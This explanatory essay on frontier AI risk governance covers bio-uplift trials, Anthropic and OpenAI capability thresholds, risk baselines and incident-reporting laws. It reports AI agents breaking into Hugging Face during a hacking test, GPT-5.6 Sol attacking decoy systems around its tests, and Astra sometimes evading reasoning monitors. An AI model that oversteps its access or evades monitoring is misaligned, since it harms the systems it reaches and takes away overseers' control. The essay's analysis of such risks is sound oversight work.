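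Slowing the spread also has drawbacks. Open-weight models let people keep their data private and let researchers study them in ways that closed models don't. Moonshot argues that they also help defenders, such as teams checking old code that seldom gets a security review, and that abilities should spread gradually. A single developer's restraint achieves little if its rivals don't do the same, as DeepSeek's higher score suggests. A government could impose the same limits on every developer in its country, but Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

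Pilz and colleagues favour restrictions mainly for abilities that help attackers much more than defenders. Software is a relatively hopeful case, because defenders can use the same search as attackers to find flaws, and one repair can protect millions of computers. Defence may be much harder in biology, where someone with a weaker model might design a toxic agent for which even the best model could not easily find a cure. Developing and testing a drug usually takes years, far longer than any lag evaluators have measured for open-weight models.

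## Biological weapons: spreading known skills or enabling new ones

AI could increase the danger from biological weapons by giving untrained people skills that experts already have, so that more people could make a known weapon. It could also help experts make a weapon that nobody has made before.

When AI helps untrained people do what experts already can, that is diffusion of an existing human ability. If AI helped experts do something that neither people nor AI systems could do before, that would be a new capability in the strictest sense. As with hybrid corn, it helps to ask who the capability is new to. The first AI model able to coach a beginner through difficult laboratory work would have a capability that is new to AI, even if everything the beginner learned was already known to people.

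The two dangers also need different tests. To test whether AI spreads known skills, evaluators can give it to some beginners, withhold it from others and compare how well they do. But evaluators testing whether AI could help create an unprecedented weapon have no past case to use for comparison.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a model triggers safeguards or a decision. Anthropic has a threshold for each danger, and both cover chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

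Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. In September 2026 it also treated the next version, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold. A company can treat a model this way, and apply the safeguards for that threshold, without having shown that a beginner would succeed.

Anthropic has been less sure about the higher threshold. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called that "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it concluded, again with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, and in November it concluded the same about Mythos 5.2.

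The wording of the threshold has also changed. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, the higher threshold previously described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer version requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to satisfy, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Under the old wording, it might have been hard to say that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold while also saying that it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

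Anthropic's safeguards restrict access to these abilities. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. The two products therefore have the same underlying capability, but the number of people who can use it differs.

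This approach suits the danger from beginners particularly well, because that danger grows with the number of people who can get help. It also burdens legitimate users. Anthropic launched an earlier version, Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because a sophisticated attacker can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Anthropic was also concerned about state weapons programmes, which might need only a few people with access.

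### Beginners in a real laboratory

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the other tools available. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI, and the other 77 could use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in.

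The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a long list. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or raised it from about 7% to 17%.

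The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that a participant had to succeed at all three tasks, so the chances of success on each task multiply, and one or two lucky participants can change the result. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

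Several secondary results favour AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the p-values come from one-sided tests, which check only for differences in AI's favour, and this was the most favourable of several comparisons.

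The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that AI helped people get started. The 22 results are not independent, though, because the same people went through the steps in order, and those who did well early were more likely to reach the later ones.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

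| Outcome | Success rate with AI divided by rate without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| All three central tasks, combined model | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, combined model | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

AI probably helped these beginners a little. The trial provides fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make them several times as likely to succeed, but hardly any evidence against a modest effect.

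A modest effect could still matter if AI also leads more people to try. Everyone in the trial had agreed to spend eight weeks in a laboratory, so the trial measured how often people who attempt the work succeed, not how many would attempt it. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and doubled the number of attempts, there would be 2.8 times as many successes. On the other hand, the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

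### Trials and the age of the models

The trial's results were already out of date when they appeared in February 2026. Most of the models came out before the trial started, and participants received GPT-5 in August with only about two weeks left to use it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

No one seems to have run a trial of this size with 2026 models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the earlier trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. It argues that money is not the main obstacle, because written biology tests can cost about as much. One leading test cost an estimated $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. But evaluators can run a written test on a new model within days, whereas each new trial needs another group of beginners and another eight weeks.

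A cheaper option is to re-examine the old trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) did this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, working with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on a task in which people had to choose the right components from a list before assembling them by hand.

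The original study recorded that 56 people in the AI group requested the correct components, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt. Because only 12 completed the task, the original count of 56 had made a lack of manual skill seem to be the main obstacle.

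| | People in the AI group | Share of them who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as requesting the correct components | 56 | 21% |
| Used the correct components and method | 29 | 41% |

Choosing the components required no manual skill, so a model could in principle have done it perfectly, but the models often gave wrong advice. If all 60 people who requested any components had used the right ones, and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have had better manual skills.

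Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written questions better. This suggests that a new trial would find more uplift. How much more is unknown, because nobody has tested in a laboratory whether beginners can follow the better advice.

### Why high test scores did not help beginners more

Before the trial began, leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly by their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of practical virology. Anyone judging the danger from such scores alone would have expected a much larger effect than the trial found.

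AI helps beginners answer written questions. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* discusses a trial by Zhang and colleagues in which beginners answered 5% of questions correctly without AI and 17% with it. The post calls this a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy, but an increase from 5% to 17% is a 3.4-fold improvement. The larger number probably refers to the odds of a correct answer. Beginners with AI still got about five in six questions wrong.

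A written test can't measure tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by doing a task or watching someone else do it. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what a healthy sample looks like, or how to hold a tool, far better than a written description can.

Relying on this barrier would be risky, though. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives them some support. Growing cells was supposed to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without an instructor or AI.

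Beginners may also use the models badly. Experts write the questions in most tests, and they know the correct terms and what information to include. A beginner may leave out an important detail and not notice that the answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model, although a picture might have shown a problem that they could not describe. Many real beginners would behave the same way, though evaluators measuring a model's best performance would call this poor elicitation.

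People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, which seems to count against this explanation. However, those who were struggling may have asked AI for more help, which could hide a real benefit. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI also came to think it was less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The test may have a ceiling. If a written test covers only 60% of what a beginner needs to know, a model that knows just that 60% gets the same perfect score as a model that knows everything. Once models approach the top score, the test can no longer show whether a new one would be more useful in practice.

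The wrong advice on choosing components shows that the missing knowledge isn't always tacit. The participants had to ask a long series of questions in which each decision depended on earlier ones, whereas most test questions are short and self-contained. A model that is usually right can still make a mistake somewhere in such a series, as in the 20-step cyberattack, and a beginner who can't spot the mistake may lose days of work.

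### Testing for something unprecedented

Evaluators can't directly test whether a model would help a team create a new weapon without trying to create one, so they have to use substitutes. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, it asked experts to look for dangerous uses of the model, measured how much the model helped people plan, and ran automated tests. Several of the automated tests addressed the threshold for known weapons, but only one addressed the threshold for novel weapons.

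Another substitute is to give experts a harmless problem that is difficult in similar ways. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had people work with the model on two scenarios, one in biology and one about rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, the report Anthropic published with the model. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the biology scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Opus 5.5.

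These are large savings, but they mostly measure speed. If people could reproduce a report in 15 days without AI, then AI did not make the task possible. A speedup could amount to a new capability in practice if it cut a project from 50 years to one, because no team would undertake the 50-year version, but a saving of three weeks is much smaller.

The graders' feasibility scores are more relevant to the higher threshold, and no report from this or any earlier exercise scored more than 3 out of 10. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 often showed poor judgement, for example by treating a minor variation on existing work as a major novelty. It concluded that the model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but poor at recognising which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

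Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross the higher threshold, because it was only a modest improvement on earlier models. But he complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed its decision. He also expects some future model to bring a sudden change, perhaps when someone finds a way around the models' usual failures, and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

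The doubt is reasonable, because one remaining weakness can hide a lot of progress. In a hypothetical project, a team needs five kinds of expertise. A model has a 90% chance of supplying each of the first four well enough, but only a 5% chance of supplying the fifth, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

| Chance of supplying the fifth kind | Average across all five | Chance that the project succeeds |
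|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73% | 3% |
| 20% | 76% | 13% |
| 50% | 82% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% |

As the weakness disappears, the average rises by less than a quarter but the chance of success rises 18-fold. Evaluators would therefore do better to score each kind of expertise separately and watch the weakest one.

The weakness might also disappear without a new model. A team with good scientists could supply the missing judgement and leave the rest to AI. This is one reason to worry about a threshold based on whether a model could replace the best experts, since a state programme may already employ some. Better software could also help, since participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise reported serious problems with the tools around the model. The same model might do better once Anthropic or somebody else fixes them.

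A more direct test of the higher threshold would compare teams that have a leading specialist with similar teams that have a model instead. All the teams would work on the same harmless problem, and outside judges would assess the results without knowing which team produced them. If the teams with the model did as well, the model would have replaced the specialist for that kind of work. Evaluators could choose a problem that scientists have solved but whose solution they haven't yet published, so that the judges know a good answer exists and the model can't have memorised it.

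Even this test would leave a lot of uncertainty. Any field has few leading specialists, and most are busy, so few teams could take part. If 16 teams used a model and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 17%. A solved problem also shows only that a model can rediscover something humans were able to find, and a harmless problem may lack whatever makes a weapon difficult to develop. Evaluators would need to decide beforehand which result would count as crossing the threshold, because they could easily dismiss a surprising success by concluding that the problem had been too simple.

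## Company frameworks and laws: where the warning thresholds sit

Anthropic's two biological thresholds separate help with known weapons from help with new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Under this policy, the company adds safeguards once its models reach certain levels of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or speeding up AI research. The framework covers only severe harm, defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most cases in incident databases are far less severe.

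### High and Critical

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the "Critical" level could open new ones.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole technical process without people |
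| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

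A model rated High generally needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage if someone stole it or if it acted on its own.

High and Critical describe routes to harm, not whether earlier AI systems had the same capability, so they only resemble the distinction between diffusion and new capability. The first model able to guide a beginner in making a known weapon would have a new capability but would only be rated High. A model that met the Critical threshold would still be Critical if nine other companies had already built one, even though it would add nothing to the capability frontier.

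### What "net new" means

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is net new if, without frontier AI, it could not be caused "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, as an example of a baseline for comparison.

This test is broad enough to count much of the spread of existing capabilities as net new. An attack that a state agency could already have carried out in 2021 is net new if AI lets a lone criminal do it, or lets the agency carry out a thousand for the cost of one.

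The fixed 2021 baseline keeps the standard from slipping as models improve, but it also means that an ability every chatbot has had for years still counts as net new. The test can show that AI as a whole has made a harm easier, but showing whether this year's rise in that harm comes from this year's models would require a more recent baseline.

### The first Critical model

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026, after it tested an unreleased model called Astra and could not rule out that the model had Critical ability in cybersecurity. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate incident in which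 its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a hacking test.

OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released the model broadly (*Safety overview*, 2026), though it had planned to limit the most advanced hacking functions to selected testers at first. The release came 27 days after the first warning.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark on which Mythos Preview had fully exploited 18 of 41 flaws that spring. OpenAI worried that its model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a similar test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system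 and turned them into working attacks.

This is good evidence that Astra met OpenAI's definition, but weaker evidence that the frontier advanced in August. OpenAI compared Astra with its own earlier model, not with Mythos, which could already find unknown flaws in major browsers and operating systems. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, but another company's model may have reached that level earlier. A list of such announcements would record when each company decided that its model had met the company's own threshold.

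The framework also left the response to a Critical model unfinished. OpenAI had committed to halting development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, pointed out that the company had not yet specified any. OpenAI worked them out within weeks, while smaller-scale work on Astra continued. This may not have broken the rule, since until 1 September the company had said only that Critical ability was possible. But a threshold is much less useful as a commitment if the company decides how to respond only after a model has reached it.

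OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still applied the April 2025 thresholds to Astra. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier training run of this kind before continuing it. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

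### More dangerous than what?

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline the evaluator picks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including the world at an earlier date, the company's own last model and a competitor's model. In a hypothetical case where a tenth of attempts at some attack succeed with a new model's help, the marginal risk depends on how many would succeed under the chosen baseline.

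| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Success with the new model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| The company's last model | 9% | 10% | 1 point |
| A competitor's model | 10% | 10% | None |

All three answers are correct. The comparison with no AI measures how much danger AI has added in total. The comparison with the company's last model measures what the release changes for someone who uses only that company's products, and the comparison with a competitor's model measures what it changes for someone who could use either company's.

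A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large increase. If a company accepts any model that adds no more than 5% to the risk of the one before, it could approve ten in a row and end up with

1.05^10 = 1.63

or 63% more risk than it started with. Had it kept the original model as the baseline, the same 5% limit would have stopped the second release, when the total rise reached 10.25%. Releasing more often makes the problem worse, because a company can divide one unacceptable step into several acceptable ones.

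A fixed baseline avoids this drift but becomes less realistic every year, since hardly anyone still works without AI. Companies could publish results against both baselines. A small rise over the last model and a large one over 2021 would suggest that the danger has built up gradually.

### When a competitor sets the baseline

At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to competitors. Williams and colleagues found that some of these companies could weaken their safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic's policy at the time described the extra risk in such a case as small, and committed the company to pressing the US government for regulation if it weakened its safeguards for this reason.

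Under its own conditions, OpenAI can weaken its safeguards in response to a rival only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

The argument for this approach is that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can easily use another model instead. Safeguards also cost money and frustrate legitimate users, and a strict company that loses its customers to a lax one protects fewer people. The argument is strongest when the alternative is an open-weight model. If fraudsters can already get an ability from a free model, blocking that ability in a commercial product mostly inconveniences everyone else.

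However, the argument assumes that attackers go elsewhere. In a hypothetical market, company A's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and company B's block 80%. Attackers make 100 requests, 90 to A because it is better known. Company A then weakens its safeguards until they block only 81%, still slightly more than B's.

| | Successful requests before | Successful requests after |
|---|---|---|
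| Attackers stay with the company they know | 2.9 | 19.1 |
| All attackers use company B | 20 | 20 |

If every attacker already uses B, A's decision makes no difference. If attackers don't switch models, A's decision raises the number of successes more than sixfold. Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know which model is the most dangerous, and point out that switching from a commercial service to an open-weight model can be difficult. Attackers may also gain from combining two models with different strengths.

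The argument fails almost completely for accidents. People who talk to a chatbot about suicide don't seek out the product with the weakest safeguards, so a second company that weakens its own puts more people in danger. Likewise, if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

Companies also have to assess their rivals, and even assessing themselves is hard. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A rival may keep some of its safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to assume those safeguards are weak.

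OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival partly addresses this criticism, because it stops two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. But one careless company could still lead all the others to lower their protections to just above its own.

The comparison seems defensible for open-weight models, since anyone can download and test them, but much weaker for closed models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains a related distinction. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing companies to compare their models with open ones when deciding how securely to guard their own, but found it unclear whether companies may also do this for other safety measures.

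### Limits on ability and limits on risk

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, sets the maximum acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given size. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

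Risk thresholds address what people care about and allow comparisons between dangers. If a regulator accepts the same number of expected deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons, companies can divide their safety spending accordingly. Capability thresholds might be strict in one area and lax in another without anyone noticing.

Estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and companies have an incentive to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out which abilities would push risk above that level, and bases its decisions mainly on whether a model has those abilities.

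That calculation shows why a threshold for each model misses growth in users. If each successful attack does about the same damage, then

expected attacks = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose that society will accept one successful attack in 100 years, or 0.01 a year, and that a model gives each attempt a 0.05% chance of success.

| Attempts per year | Highest acceptable chance of success | Expected attacks per year with this model |
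|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.025% | 0.02 |

The model is safe enough when ten people a year try to misuse it but too dangerous when 40 do, even though its score on every capability test stays the same. A capability threshold derived from a risk threshold is therefore correct only for a particular number of users, and should become stricter as that number grows.

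OpenAI reconsiders an existing model after a significant change in how people can use it. Its examples include the release of the model's weights and major new features, but not growth in users. The company also treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better scaffolds may appear later, and reassesses its tests as needed. Its framework therefore accounts more explicitly for better elicitation than for wider use.

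Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe a broader version of this problem in *Position*. Most rules for frontier AI focus on what a model can do before its release. But its capabilities can also grow afterwards, through better elicitation or access to something the developer never had, such as a government's classified data. Wide deployment also creates risks that no test of a single model would find. For example, if one model becomes dominant, a subtle flaw in it will affect everyone at once.

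### What the laws make companies report

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report certain incidents. Sidhu and colleagues set out what triggers a report and how soon it is due.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
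| SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury from loss of control, some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | The same incidents as SB 53 | – |

SB 53's deception clause is unusual because it applies before anyone is harmed. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Such a report could warn regulators of a new capability that victim counts do not yet reflect.

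Companies also have to publish how they manage the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does this for California and the EU's Code of Practice. It sorts models into three tiers, and for cybersecurity and biology the upper two closely match High and Critical. It also uses a lower threshold for harm, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

That bar applies to a single incident, however. Suppose a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, each in a different family. The total would exceed 50, but each incident would involve only one death. The EU's definition is better suited to this kind of harm because it covers a single death, even if the AI contributed only indirectly.

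None of these reporting triggers is a usage figure or a rate of harm. A regulator who received every report could count incidents more reliably than the press can, but would still have no measure of exposure. California requires driverless car companies to report mileage. For chatbots, the equivalent might be the monthly number of conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI can evidently estimate.

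Companies could also add usage thresholds to the documents they already write. When OpenAI decides that a model's risk is acceptable, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning for that decision might no longer hold. It could make a specific number of users one of those conditions, and repeat the assessment once the model exceeds that number.

### Watching use or watching the frontier

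The strongest case for watching deployment is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI changes the world only as people and organisations adopt it, which usually happens much more slowly than models improve, so society has time to see problems and respond. They also doubt that a developer can make a model safe in isolation, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They think the best defences are often elsewhere, such as in email filters.

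The surge in sexualised images from Grok and the espionage campaign that used Claude Code both support them. Each involved a product already available to the public, so a regulator who monitored only the frontier would have missed it.

The first reason to monitor frontier capabilities is that some harms would be so large that waiting for the first case would be too late. Another is that some frontier models exist only inside companies, where outsiders can't see growth in use. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so it had no public users when it caused harm.

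Companies may not be watching closely enough either. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools. It later gave its models decoy targets to see whether they would attack the computers around a test instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI used its hardest tasks, so the 56% rate is weak evidence of how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

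Although Astra behaved better, OpenAI found that it was generally harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the systems that read its reasoning when testers told it to. This matters because monitoring is the main way to watch how a company uses its own models.

The two sides disagree less once a company's internal use counts as deployment. Exposure is then the time AI agents spend working with access to sensitive systems, which a company could record the way an airline records flight hours. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how suddenly a new ability can cause irreversible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive for harms that grow visibly over months, but much less so for an attack that needs only one user and has to succeed only once.

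### Matching the response to the change

| What has changed | What is most likely to help | What would help less |
|---|---|---|
| More people use an existing ability | Safer product design, limits on access, support for likely victims | Delaying the next model |
| Someone has built a better scaffold | Re-testing older models, detecting linked requests, rules for whoever runs the scaffold | Testing only the bare model |
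| An open-weight model has caught up | Faster repairs and other defences | Banning accounts at closed companies |
| A model has a new capability | Safeguards during development, restricted release, a pause if necessary | Waiting for incident counts |
| More people report the harm | Better records and correction for publicity | New limits on AI |

Goemans and colleagues suggest that when the model is the wrong place to apply rules, governments could regulate the products that companies build on models, the organisations that provide them, the way people delegate work to AI agents, or the data centres that run them. Data centres are relevant to scaffolds because an attack that needs thousands of attempts also needs a lot of computing power.

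Each approach has gaps. An attacker who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't need to rent computing power from a data centre, and a rule for commercial products won't bind a criminal who writes his own software. Goemans and colleagues therefore want these measures to supplement rules for models, not replace them. They also stress general resilience. A hospital with good backups recovers faster from an attack, whether the attacker used a new model, an old one or no AI at all.

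### Acting on a probability

Often nobody can establish the cause in time, so a decision has to rest on how likely it is. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous new capability, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of missing a real one. Acting costs F if the alarm is false, which has a probability of 1 − p. Doing nothing costs M if the danger is real, which has a probability of p. Acting is cheaper on average when

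(1 − p) × F < p × M

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the warning threshold is a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A company that waited until it thought a new capability more likely than not would act far too late.

The best threshold differs between responses, because some false alarms cost much more than others. These ratios are again invented.

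| Response | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| More testing and monitoring | 99 | 1% |
| Restricted access | 9 | 10% |
| A long halt to development | 3 | 25% |

OpenAI's treatment of Astra followed this general pattern. It tightened security and monitoring when it could not rule out Critical ability, and gave the model its formal designation only after more tests. OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of the cheaper measures, added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

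Evidence from a test can move the probability across the threshold. Suppose an evaluator thinks at first that a model has a 5% chance of having a new capability. Her test detects 80% of real ones and gives a false alarm for 10% of other models. A positive result raises the probability to

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%

and a negative one lowers it to about 1%. With a threshold of 10%, she should act on the positive result, even though it is probably a false alarm.

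The simple rule assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a share s, the threshold becomes F/(F + sM). With a miss still nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 18% for a response that prevents half the harm. If attackers can get nearly the same ability from an open-weight model, restricting this one might prevent only a tenth of the harm, and the threshold rises to 53%. The argument for comparing a model with its competitors is therefore right that their abilities affect how much harm a safeguard would prevent, but that is only one of the quantities in the calculation.

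The best threshold also depends on who bears the consequences. A company bears most of the losses from its own false alarms, through delays and lost sales, but the public bears most of the harm from a miss. If the company would suffer only a third of that harm, a miss is three times as bad for it as a false alarm, instead of nine times, and its own best threshold is 25% instead of 10%. Between those two thresholds, a rational company would release a model that society would want it to hold back. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, and this gap is a good reason to agree.
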